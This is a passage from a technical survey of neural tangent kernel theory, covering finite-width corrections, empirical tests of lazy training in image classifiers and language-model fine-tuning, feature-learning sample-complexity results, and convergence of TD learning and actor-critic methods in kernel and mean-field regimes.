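A kernel that varies a lot between random starts cannot be close to a fixed limit. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved how much it varies in a fully connected ReLU network with *d* layers of width *n*:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[K(x,x)]^2} \simeq e^{5d/n},$$

up to constant factors, where the averages run over random initial weights. A ratio of 1 would mean that every start gives the same kernel value.

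The number 5 comes from the variance of a single layer's random factor. A layer of *n* ReLU units multiplies the squared length of the signal by (2/*n*) Σ max(*g_i*, 0)², for independent standard normal *g_i*. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/*n*, so its square averages 1 + 5/*n*. Over *d* independent layers, the average square of the product is (1 + 5/*n*)^*d*, or about e^(5*d*/*n*). Each layer's contribution to the kernel is the squared length of the signal entering the layer times the squared length of the gradient coming back to it, so it contains the random factors of nearly all the layers.

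If the formula held exactly, the kernel value of a 10-layer network of width 100 would have a standard deviation of 81% of its mean. At width 1,000 it would be 23% with 10 layers and 81% with 100 layers. For layers of different widths, the sum of 1/*n_j* over the layers replaces *d*/*n*, so one layer of 20 units adds as much variation as 50 layers of 1,000.

Hanin and Nica also calculated how much the first gradient step on a single input changes the kernel there. Per unit of learning rate, the average relative change is of order

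$$\frac{d^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5d/n},$$

where *n*₀ is the number of input features. Doubling the depth thus takes roughly four times the width to keep the change equally small. The result covers one input and one step, and Hanin and Nica leave open whether larger batches behave the same way.

Averaging the kernel over seeds hides how much it varies between networks. Hanin and Nica's formula for the average of *K*(*x*, *x*) does not contain the width. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, proved that ReLU networks need no finite-width correction on the diagonal of the kernel matrix. They also computed the leading corrections for arbitrary pairs of inputs, and these matched the statistics of randomly drawn networks from a width of about 20. The average kernel of a narrow network may therefore be easy to predict, even though people train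 a single network, whose kernel can be far from that average.

### How the initial weights change the answer

Hanin and Nica's theorem assumes weights with variance 2/*n*, the usual choice for ReLU networks. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, used variance σ²/*n* and varied σ². Each ReLU layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by σ²/2 during backpropagation. Over 20 layers, the variance is multiplied by about 3,300 when σ² = 3 and by about 0.003 when σ² = 1.5.

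They drew 200 random initializations for each setting, at widths from 50 to 500. With σ² = 1 or 1.5, the ratio above stayed near 1 at every depth, but with σ² = 3 it grew exponentially with depth divided by width. They then trained ReLU and tanh networks of width 256 on 128 handwritten digits. When gradients grew through the layers, the kernel changed a lot during training, especially in deeper networks. It changed little at any depth when gradients shrank.

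In that second result, most of the 20-layer networks with shrinking gradients never reached a low training loss at the learning rate used. The activations on different inputs become nearly identical in such a network, which makes the kernel matrix close to singular. A kernel that stays fixed because the network isn't learning is not evidence for a theorem about successful training. In 2022 Seleznova and Kutyniok proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* that both the initial weights and the depth-to-width ratio strongly affect the kernel when depth and width are comparable.

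### Image classifiers against their kernels

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran the most systematic comparison of that period. They trained fully connected networks (three layers of 2,048 units) and convolutional networks (eight layers of 512 channels) to classify CIFAR-10 images. The baseline used squared loss and a small constant learning rate, as the theory assumes. They changed one training practice at a time and compared the results with exact kernel regression at infinite width.

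The kernels were more accurate than the fully connected networks and the convolutional networks that flatten their final layer. They were less accurate than convolutional networks with global average pooling, although careful preprocessing of the images narrowed that gap to 1–2 percentage points. Averaging the predictions of several fully connected networks closed most of their gap to the kernel, so the single networks were less accurate mainly because of their random initial weights. The kernel that corresponds to training only the output layer usually did better than the full NTK.

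Two common practices broke the match between networks and kernels:

- Large learning rates. Above a critical value, which is 3 in the two-point example, the linearised model would diverge, but a real network can move to a flatter region of the loss and keep training. This added one or two percentage points for most architectures and five for one type of convolutional network.
- Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The penalty in NeuralUCB pulls them towards their initial values instead, so it keeps a network lazy. Weight decay with early stopping added 10 to 15 points to the accuracy of the flattened convolutional networks, which put them ahead of their kernels.

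Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a network follows its kernel, because two classifiers that are each right on 60% of images can disagree on 80% of them. The linearised network can also do badly because it trains too slowly. Lee and colleagues trained a linearised pooling network for over 10 million steps, and it misclassified more than 10% of its training images. Its test accuracy was about 70%, below both the real network and the infinite-width kernel. Pooling makes the kernel matrix about 1,000 times worse conditioned, so the slowest directions hardly train. Solving the regression directly avoids this but needs 64-bit arithmetic, because 32-bit rounding errors swamp the smallest eigenvalues of pooling kernels at around 10,000 images.

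Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, compared LeNet, a small digit classifier, and AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, with their linearised versions. AlexNet classified ImageNet images of ten kinds of snake. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and "×60" means 60 times the standard width.

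| Network | Data | Real network | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet ×60 | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet ×60 | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | snakes | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet ×4 | snakes | 57.0 | 39.2 |

On MNIST, the linearised LeNet at standard width did about as well as logistic regression on the raw pixels. Samarin and colleagues tracked the outputs of the ordinary and linearised LeNets on single validation images during training. The outputs diverged immediately at the standard width and stayed closer in wider networks. Widening almost closed the accuracy gap between the two LeNets on MNIST, but not on the harder tasks.

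Some of these gaps have causes other than feature learning. The linearised version of standard LeNet could not have fitted CIFAR-10, because fitting ten outputs on 50,000 images means solving 500,000 equations with about 60,000 weights. The linearised AlexNet was about 25 points behind the real one at the settings that suited the real network, but raising the learning rate tenfold cut this gap to 18. Each figure comes from a single run, and the AlexNet numbers are uncertain by about two points because the test set had 500 images.

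### Three predictions that failed

In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested the practical benefits expected of the kernel regime.

A theorem guarantees that natural gradient descent, which takes the geometry of the outputs into account, trains quickly if the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive and the gradients barely change within a certain distance of the initial weights. For a two-layer ReLU network and 16 data points, the eigenvalue became clearly positive at a width of about 500, but the gradient condition failed even at a width of 10 million. On 400 CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet (a widened residual network) missed the gradient condition by many orders of magnitude.

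This failure is limited evidence against almost linear training. Wenger and colleagues moved the weights in random directions to the edge of the theorem's region, at least three times as far as training a linearised network would move them. For the two inputs 60 degrees apart with labels 1 and −1, the condition would hold only above about 32,000 units, but the kernel's average change over the real training distance is already small enough at about 3,300. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary for fast convergence, so a network can violate it and still train almost linearly.

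In a more direct bandit experiment, Wenger and colleagues ran NeuralUCB with the exploration factor γ that the theory prescribes, instead of the tuned constant that Zhou and colleagues had used. On standard classification tasks, its regret was often no better than that of random choice. The formula for γ contains error terms that grow with the number of rounds and shrink with the width *m* only as *m*^(−1/6), so γ quickly became huge and the algorithm explored almost all the time. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference, and it shrinks *m*^(−1/6) by only a third. A constant γ of 0.01 worked best, but a user would not know that value in advance. Estimating the scale of the uncertainty from the rewards during the run came close to the best constant. The main runs used PyTorch's default scaling, not the theorem's.

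The third prediction is that wide networks forget less when they learn one task after another, because their weights hardly move. This held for a two-layer network on rotated digits. For WideResNets on image tasks, width reduced forgetting only if training on each task stopped early, which also meant the networks had learned less that they could forget. When Wenger and colleagues trained the networks to high accuracy on each task, wider networks did not forget less, and their weights still moved a long way.

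### The case for the kernel picture

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that critics overstate how little a lazy network learns. The hidden layer as a whole still changes, even though each unit barely does. In a two-layer network with output weights ±1/√*m*, changing the output by 1 requires the vector of all hidden activations to move by at least 1, however wide the network is.

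The argument does not show that the kernel changes. At width *m*, the activation vector starts with a length of about √(*m*/2), so moving it by a distance of 1 is a 14% change at width 100 and a 1.4% change at width 10,000. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that the inner product between the activations on two inputs varies during training. But the kernel contains this inner product divided by the width, so the variation vanishes as the width goes to infinity. Their result is therefore compatible with a fixed kernel and does not affect the guarantees.

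Their measurements are harder to interpret. In a ReLU network trained on text, the last hidden layer moved by a total of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. Under lazy training, tripling the width should leave the total about the same and cut the largest change in any single unit by a factor of about 1.7. Both rose instead, the largest change from 0.096 to 0.138, so the two runs do not show the network approaching the infinite-width limit. This could be because the training settings suited one width better than the other.

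The second part of the paper concerns depth. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, the kernel value between two different inputs, divided by the value of an input with itself, tends to 1/4 as the network gets deeper. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, this ratio is 0.47 with one hidden layer, 0.45 with two and 0.43 with three. If every such ratio were exactly 1/4, kernel regression on *n* labels would predict their sum divided by *n* + 3 at every new input, so an extremely deep network of this kind would return roughly the average label.

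St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that a network can avoid this if its depth grows slowly enough and training stops early. The allowed depth is of order 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the similarity of the activations on two nearby inputs after one hidden layer. This expression is about 1.6 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 81 for inputs 1 degree apart. The theorem assumes that the width is far larger than the depth, so it does not contradict Hanin and Nica. Its bound on the predictions grows in proportion to *n*, which rules out an explosion but does not guarantee accuracy.

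In *Depth-induced NTK*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025) obtain a kernel by letting depth go to infinity in a network whose layers have shortcuts to the output. They prove that this kernel stays fixed under certain conditions, including that every layer shrinks its signal. Seleznova and Kutyniok found nearly fixed kernels in a similar setting.

### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

The best evidence for near-kernel training in practice comes from pretrained models that have already learned most of what they need. Training is lazy when κ is small, and κ is proportional to the initial error, so a model that starts with a tenth of the error has a tenth of the κ, other things being equal.

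Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied whether fine-tuning is kernel-like on 14 language tasks. They call training kernel-like if each step changes the output as the first-order expansion predicts and the gradient stays close to its value before fine-tuning. To fine-tune a model to judge film reviews, one can add a new output layer, or append "It was" and a blank to the review and compare the model's probabilities for words such as "great" and "terrible". The second method uses an ability the model already has, so the initial error can be small.

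Kernel regression on the model's gradients performed well with a meaningful prompt but poorly with a new output layer. In the cases where it performed well, the kernel could often describe how fine-tuning proceeded. The kernel also depends on the optimiser. Early in training, Adam, the usual choice for language models, behaves roughly like an algorithm that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The matching kernel is the inner product of one input's gradient with the signs of the other input's gradient, and it is not symmetric. A guarantee for gradient descent with the ordinary NTK therefore does not apply to Adam, even when fine-tuning is lazy.

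*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) measured the kernel in a larger model, LLaMA 3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It compared kernel matrices from before and after fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, at four depths and five token positions. The alignment between the two matrices was above 0.95 in every case, with a median of 0.98. The paper does not treat this as proof that training was exactly lazy, because the kernel still changed early in training, and uses the theory as a guide to design.

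Alignment is usually the cosine of the angle between two matrices treated as vectors, and high values are easy to reach. An alignment of 0.98 still allows a 20% difference between the matrices after the best rescaling. The kernel matrix of the two inputs 60 degrees apart has an alignment of 0.95 with the identity matrix, even though training on one input would not affect the other at all if the kernel matrix were the identity.

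A developer can also encourage fine-tuning to stay lazy by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) do this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* and prove a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version. The bound grows with training time, and strengthening the penalty does not bring it to zero. A penalty that is too strong can also keep the model from learning the task.

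### Reinforcement learning agents

There is less evidence for agents. Achiam and colleagues measured only untrained networks, and St-Arnaud and colleagues used the infinite-width kernel instead of a network in their 2026 experiments, so neither group tested whether an agent's finite network behaves like its kernel while the agent learns. Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky found changing gradients in simulations, but only for a fixed policy.

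*Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) computed the kernels of finite agents every 10,000 environment steps on batches of 256 observations and actions, and plotted them early, midway and late in a run of about a million steps. Such a comparison is easiest to interpret if the 256 inputs stay the same, because otherwise a change in the matrix could come from the kernel or from the agent visiting new states. A linearised agent trained alongside the real one should first use the real network's targets, to isolate the linearisation error, and then its own, to show how far bootstrapping amplifies that error.

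### From measurements to a verdict

The acceptable gap between a network and its linearised version depends on the guarantee. In NeuralUCB, a gap of at most ε on every action adds at most 2ε to the regret of a round, so it adds at most √*T* over *T* rounds if ε is below 1/(2√*T*). In TD learning, an error of ε in every target can shift the final values by ε/(1 − γ). In the natural policy gradient, τ grows to about √*T* after *T* updates and multiplies the actor's error.

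| Guarantee | What to measure | Largest acceptable value |
|---|---|---|
| Training fits the labels | Largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the change in the kernel matrix | λ₀/4 |
| NeuralUCB regret | Gap on all offered actions | 0.005 for 10,000 rounds |
| TD learning for a fixed policy | Gap on the states the policy visits | 0.1 for a final error of 1 with γ = 0.9 |
| Natural policy gradient | Gap in the actor's output | Well below 0.01 after 10,000 updates |

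With these thresholds, the checks run as follows:

1. If the network did not reach a low loss, discard the kernel measurements and fix the training first.
2. If λ₀ is no larger than the rounding error, the guarantee does not apply, however little the kernel moves.
3. If the optimiser, loss, weight decay or learning rate differs from the theorem's, measure with the real recipe. A match under the theorem's recipe says little about the one in use.
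4. If the gap exceeds the threshold, the proof does not describe this network. The algorithm may still work, as NeuralUCB did when it beat its own linearised version, but the theorem is not the reason.
5. If the gap is too large but shrinks with width, use the measured rate to estimate the width needed. Going from 0.1 to 0.005 takes 400 times the width if the gap falls as *m*^(−1/2), and 64 million times if it falls as *m*^(−1/6).
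6. If the gap stays below the threshold, repeat the test with new seeds. It takes 59 passes without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of random starts would fail.
7. If all of this succeeds, put the measured λ₀, effective dimension and norm into the bound. The guarantee is useful only if the result is smaller than the worst possible regret or error.

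## Guarantees when the kernel changes during training

The guarantees so far treat any change in the kernel as an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Other approaches model the change. One starts from the fixed kernel and adds corrections in powers of 1/width. Another scales the network so that its hidden units change by about the same amount during training at every width.

### Corrections in powers of 1/width

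The training errors follow *r′* = −*K*(*t*)*r* exactly, so the missing piece is an equation for *K*(*t*). The kernel depends on the weights, and the weights move along the gradients of the output. By the chain rule,

$$K'(x_1,x_2) = -\sum_j O_3(x_1,x_2,x_j)\,r_j, \qquad O_3(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\langle \nabla K(x_1,x_2),\nabla f(x_3)\rangle.$$

*O*₃ changes at a rate set by *O*₄, which comes from *O*₃ in the same way, and the chain continues indefinitely. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2019) and *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) derived this chain in the same month.

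The later quantities in the chain are smaller. *O*₃ and *O*₄ are of order 1/*m*, while *O*₅ and *O*₆ are of order 1/*m*². To first order in 1/*m*, *O*₄ therefore stays at its initial value, and the chain closes. Leaving out the sums over the data,

$$K(t) \approx K(0) - \int_0^t O_3\,r(s)\,ds + \int_0^t\!\!\int_0^s O_4\,r(u)\,r(s)\,du\,ds.$$

Everything on the right is known before training starts, because *O*₃ and *O*₄ come from the initial weights and *r* from the fixed-kernel solution.

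The earlier model with output α × *a* × *w*, in which α² plays the role of the width, shows how accurate the formula is. The model starts at *a* = 1 and *w* = 0, and its output is trained towards 1. Here *O*₃ is 4α² times the output, which is zero at the start, and *O*₄ is 4α²*K*. The formula gives a final kernel of α² + 2, which is growth by a factor of 1 + 2/α². The exact factor is √(1 + 4/α²). At α = 10 both give growth of about 2% and agree to within 0.02 percentage points. At α = 1 the formula gives a factor of 3, while the exact factor is 2.24.

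Dyer and Gur-Ari's rule for the size of each term is a conjecture, though they proved it for networks with linear activations, for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal, and for smooth networks with one hidden layer. They also measured how such averages scale with width in networks with three hidden layers, at widths from 128 to 8,192. For one average that governs the kernel's change, the rule predicts an exponent of −1, and the fits gave −0.98 for linear, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh networks.

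For deep networks with smooth activations, Huang and Yau bound the kernel's rate of change by (1 + *t*)/*m*, up to logarithms. Gradient flow then fits *n* points if the width *m* is of order *n*³/λ³, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix. They also bound the error from cutting the chain off at any even level. For a chain that stops at *O*₄, this bound requires every set of nine training inputs to be linearly independent, so the inputs need at least nine features.

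The bound on the truncated chain holds only up to a time of order √(λ*m*/*n*). With 100 examples, λ = 0.1 and a width of 10,000, that is about 3, ignoring constants and logarithms. Fitting the data takes a time of order *n*/λ = 1,000, so the bound covers only the very beginning of training. Covering all of it would require a width of about a billion.

### What the diagram method computes

Dyer and Gur-Ari's diagrams give the power of the width in each term but not its coefficient. A 2025 method by Guillen and colleagues gives the coefficients for fully connected networks. At order 1/width, a small set of functions of four inputs describes how the outputs and the kernel vary together across random initializations. The method's diagrams give a layer-by-layer recursion for each function, like the one for the infinite-width kernel. The method also gives the first correction to the average kernel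 as a sum of five diagrams.

The match with randomly drawn networks mentioned earlier comes from comparing numerical solutions of these recursions for GeLU networks with averages over 100,000 random initializations. Guillen and colleagues also proved that the initial variance that keeps the infinite-width kernel from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth does the same at finite width. A check on ReLU networks of width 200 with up to 30 layers agreed with this result.

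The method also gives recursions for the higher derivatives in *O*₃ and *O*₄, which describe how the kernel starts to change during training. But the comparisons used untrained networks, so they confirm the statistics at initialization and don't test the predicted change.

### When the expansion fails

An expansion in 1/width assumes that everything else stays fixed as the width grows. Because the kernel's variation between random starts depends on depth divided by width, Hanin and Nica suggest expanding in that ratio instead. If depth grows in proportion to width, the corrections do not shrink. They conjecture that networks with a small but nonzero ratio would be stable enough to train and could still learn features.

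The amount of data also matters, because the correction to the kernel sums over pairs of training points. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU networks to fit polynomials and found that finite-width effects can appear once the number of examples reaches about the square root of the width, or about 100 examples for a width of 10,000. Beyond this point, the finite network generalised worse than the infinite one. Averaging several networks or strengthening feature learning delayed the transition.

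### Dividing the output by *m*

The mean-field scaling writes the two-layer network as

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x)$$

and multiplies the step size by *m*. Consider a single training input *x* of length 1 with label 1, fixed random output signs and a trained first layer. Under gradient flow, each unit that is on for *x* moves along *x* at the rate *a_r*(1 − *f*). Units with a positive sign move towards *x*, and units with a negative sign move away from it until they switch off.

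This has an exact solution for an infinitely wide network. Each positive unit that starts active moves by 3.2, which raises the average value of *w_r* · *x* among these units from 0.8 to 4.0. Almost all the negative units that started active become inactive, which halves the kernel value at *x*. With the 1/√*m* scaling, each active unit moves by only 2/√*m*, which is 0.2 at width 100 and 0.002 at width one million, and the kernel hardly changes.

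In deeper networks, dividing every layer's output by its width would make the signal vanish, so maximal-update scaling sets each layer's initial weight scale and learning rate separately. This lets every layer's activations change as much as stable training allows. For the two-layer network, maximal-update scaling is the same as the mean-field scaling.

In the mean-field limit, the network is represented by a probability distribution over hidden units, and training changes that distribution. According to *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023), earlier proofs bound the gap between a finite network and this limit by a term of order 1/√width. The limit is harder to use than a fixed kernel because the distribution follows a nonlinear equation that rarely has a closed-form solution.

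### A target that a fixed kernel learns slowly

Features that change during training can reduce the number of samples needed by orders of magnitude. Suppose the inputs are standard normal vectors with *d* coordinates, and the label is a polynomial of degree *q* in a single hidden combination of them, *z* = *x* · θ. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it gives no advantage over learning an arbitrary polynomial of degree *q* in all *d* coordinates. There are about *d*^*q*/*q*! linearly independent polynomials of this kind, and the fixed kernel needs on the order of *d*^*q* samples.

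Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a trained two-layer network needs only about *d* samples and *d* steps, up to powers of log *d* and a constant that depends on *q*. This is close to the fewest samples possible, since θ has *d* unknown entries.

Their proof depends on using the same examples more than once. For example, suppose the target is *y* = *z*³ − 3*z*. The average of *yz* is zero, so a gradient step that multiplies inputs by labels has no component along θ on average. Suppose a unit starts at zero and takes two steps on the same example. The first step moves its weights by a multiple of *yx*. At the second step, the unit's input is therefore a multiple of *y*, and its slope is a nonlinear function of *y*. The second update then contains terms such as *y*³*x*, which point along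 θ on average because the average of *y*³*z* is 324. With fresh examples at every step, these terms do not appear because the weights are independent of the new example.

The table shows how the number of samples scales for this cubic target, ignoring constants and logarithms. The one-pass result assumes the learner already knows the polynomial and only has to find θ.

| Method | Samples | *d* = 100 | *d* = 1,000 |
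|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation-invariant kernel | *d*³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| One pass of SGD, each example used once | *d*² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| SGD that reuses its batches | *d* | 100 | 1,000 |

The training procedure is unusual. It trains the first layer until the units line up with θ, then trains the output layer, with random biases, to fit the polynomial. Each unit also has its own polynomial activation function. But Lee and colleagues saw the same gap in an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 units. Full-batch gradient descent reached a low test error on the cubic target with roughly *d* samples, while one-pass SGD failed to find θ even partly with many more samples.

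Other results need about *d* samples to learn with more ordinary training, but they cover narrower classes of targets. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) covers ReLU networks and polynomials that always increase along θ. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) trains a standard network with minibatch SGD on XOR, a target that depends on two features and that a kernel method needs about *d*² samples to learn.

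This may help explain why NeuralUCB beat its linearised version. Two of the three synthetic rewards in Zhou and colleagues' experiments depend on only one direction in the 20-dimensional feature space, and one of these is a pure quadratic. A model with fixed features has to fit all 210 quadratic terms, while training can adapt a network's features to that direction. The separation theorems do not prove this explanation, because they assume independent normal inputs, whereas a bandit algorithm chooses its own data.

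### Several hidden directions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, extended the result to polynomials of any fixed number of hidden directions. They again train the network layer by layer, which takes about *d* samples and *d*² time.

Near the start, each unit's weights behave as if training repeatedly multiplied them by a fixed matrix, the average of *x x*ᵀ weighted by a function of the label. The matrix has large eigenvalues along the hidden directions and smaller ones from sampling noise. Suppose two hidden directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, noise directions have at most 0.4, and *d* = 10,000. After 3 multiplications, the weights' combined component along the noise directions is still larger than their component along the hidden ones. After 10, the component along the second hidden direction is 11%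 of that along the first, and the combined noise is about 1%. After 30, the second component is down to 0.1%, and every unit points almost entirely along the first direction. Training of the first layer must therefore stop at an intermediate time, which grows with *d*.

The theorem requires the matrix to have a nonzero eigenvalue for every hidden direction. This condition fails for *z*³ − 3*z* with squared, absolute or Huber loss, because the label changes sign with *z*, the weighting changes sign with the label, and the average cancels to zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that a different loss can avoid this, but the user would have to know which one to choose. They also exclude targets with a "staircase" structure, in which the network can detect some directions only after it has learned others.

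*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the exact ratio of samples to dimensions at which gradient descent starts to find a hidden direction. In a test with the target *z*² and a single GeLU unit, it counts a run as successful when the correlation with the true direction exceeds 1/2. This partial recovery does not by itself give a small prediction error.

Some non-polynomial functions of a single direction remain hard to learn. For these, the generative exponent, *s*, measures how much the best transformation of the label can help. Lee and colleagues' bound is *d*^(*s*−1) samples when *s* is above 2. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) notes that this exceeds what the best efficient algorithms need by a factor of *d*^(*s*/2−1). With *s* = 4 and *d* = 100, the network's bound is a million samples, against about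 10,000 for those algorithms.

### TD learning in both regimes

For learning values and policies, the kernel regime gives convergence rates but rules out feature learning, while mean-field results allow feature learning but usually have weaker guarantees or hold only in the limit of infinite width and time. *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (Agazzi and Lu, 2019) analyses both regimes for a fixed policy. It studies the original TD(λ) algorithm, whose targets can include rewards from several time steps ahead, without projection or averaging and in the limit of very small step sizes. In the kernel, or lazy, regime, Agazzi and Lu multiply the model's output by a large constant α, as Chizat and colleagues do.

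| Regime | State space | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, with an independent gradient for every state | Finite | Estimates converge exponentially fast to the true values |
| Lazy, fewer weights than states | Finite or infinite | Estimates converge exponentially fast to a local fixed point |
| Mean-field, infinitely wide | Finite or infinite | If training converges, the limit is the true value function |

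The first result needs a finite state space because a model with finitely many weights cannot have independent gradients at infinitely many states. It also needs α to exceed a threshold that contains the factor 192/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, true values of norm 10 and every other constant equal to about 1, the result requires α above 192,000. Agazzi and Lu's simulation of this case used α = 500.

In the second result, the error of the fixed point is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the linearised model can achieve, plus a term of order 1/α. For γ = 0.9, this factor is 10 with one-step targets (λ = 0) and 1.9 with λ = 0.9.

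Agazzi and Lu tested the second result on the spiral example. TD learning diverged as usual with α = 1 but converged with α = 100. The enlarged model has to move only along a short, almost straight piece of the spiral. It stops at a local fixed point, which is all the theorem guarantees.

The mean-field proof is by contradiction. It assumes that the distribution over units settles while the value estimates are still wrong. The TD error, averaged over next states, is then a nonzero function of the state. Hidden units can together approximate any function, so some setting of the hidden weights gives an activation that correlates with this error. Any unit with such hidden weights has an output weight that keeps growing, which contradicts the assumption that the distribution has settled. The argument needs units near every possible setting of the hidden weights. The initial distribution provides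 them, and because training moves units continuously, it cannot open a gap in finite time.

This does not establish whether the distribution converges. Agazzi and Lu attribute the difficulty to the same nonlinearity that lets the network represent more functions.

In 2020 Zhang, Cai and colleagues went further, proving, also through the mean-field limit, that TD learning and Q-learning with two-layer networks converge to the global minimum of the projected Bellman error at a sublinear rate while the hidden representation changes. For a finite network, their bound includes an approximation error that shrinks as the width grows.

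### Actor-critic between the two scalings

The output can also be divided by *N*^β, where *N* is the number of hidden units and β is between 1/2 and 1. Georgoudios, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026) use this scaling for both the actor and the critic in *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms*. They assume finitely many states and actions and a smooth, bounded activation function. They scale the learning rates as *N*^(2β−2), so the outputs train at the same speed for every β.

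They expand the trained outputs around their infinite-width limit. The first non-random correction has size *N*^(β−1), and the distribution of hidden units moves by the same amount. The correction from the random initial weights has size *N*^(1/2−β). The table shows both sizes for 10,000 units, without constants. The theorems do not cover the two ends of the range of β.

| β | Movement of the hidden units | Random part of the output |
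|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The random term has size *N*^(1/2−β), so its variance falls as *N*^(1−2β), although the abstract calls *N*^(1/2−β) the variance. The larger of the two corrections is smallest at β = 3/4, where both are of order *N*^(−1/4).

For every β below 1, the movement of the units vanishes as the network widens, so the limit is training with a fixed kernel, and β only determines how fast the network approaches it. In that limit, the critic converges to the values of the current policy and the actor converges to a stationary point, which need not be an optimal policy. The critic's error is of the same order as the exploration rate, 1/(1 + log²(1 + *t*)), where *t* is the number of steps divided by *N*. With 10,000 units, this rate takes about 210 million steps to fall to 0.01. The expansion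 holds over a fixed training time, with constants that depend on that time, so it gives no error bound for a finite network that trains indefinitely.

In experiments on a small forest-management problem, with γ = 0.7, 10,000 hidden units and 100 runs per setting, values of β near 1 gave the fastest convergence and the smallest spread between runs. Georgoudios and colleagues suggest that the non-random corrections fade quickly during training, so the random ones dominate, which would explain why β = 3/4 was not the best.

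A smaller spread alone is not evidence of feature learning. The random term in the expansion starts as the network's random initial output, and initializing the hidden units in pairs whose outputs cancel would remove that output at β = 1/2 too.
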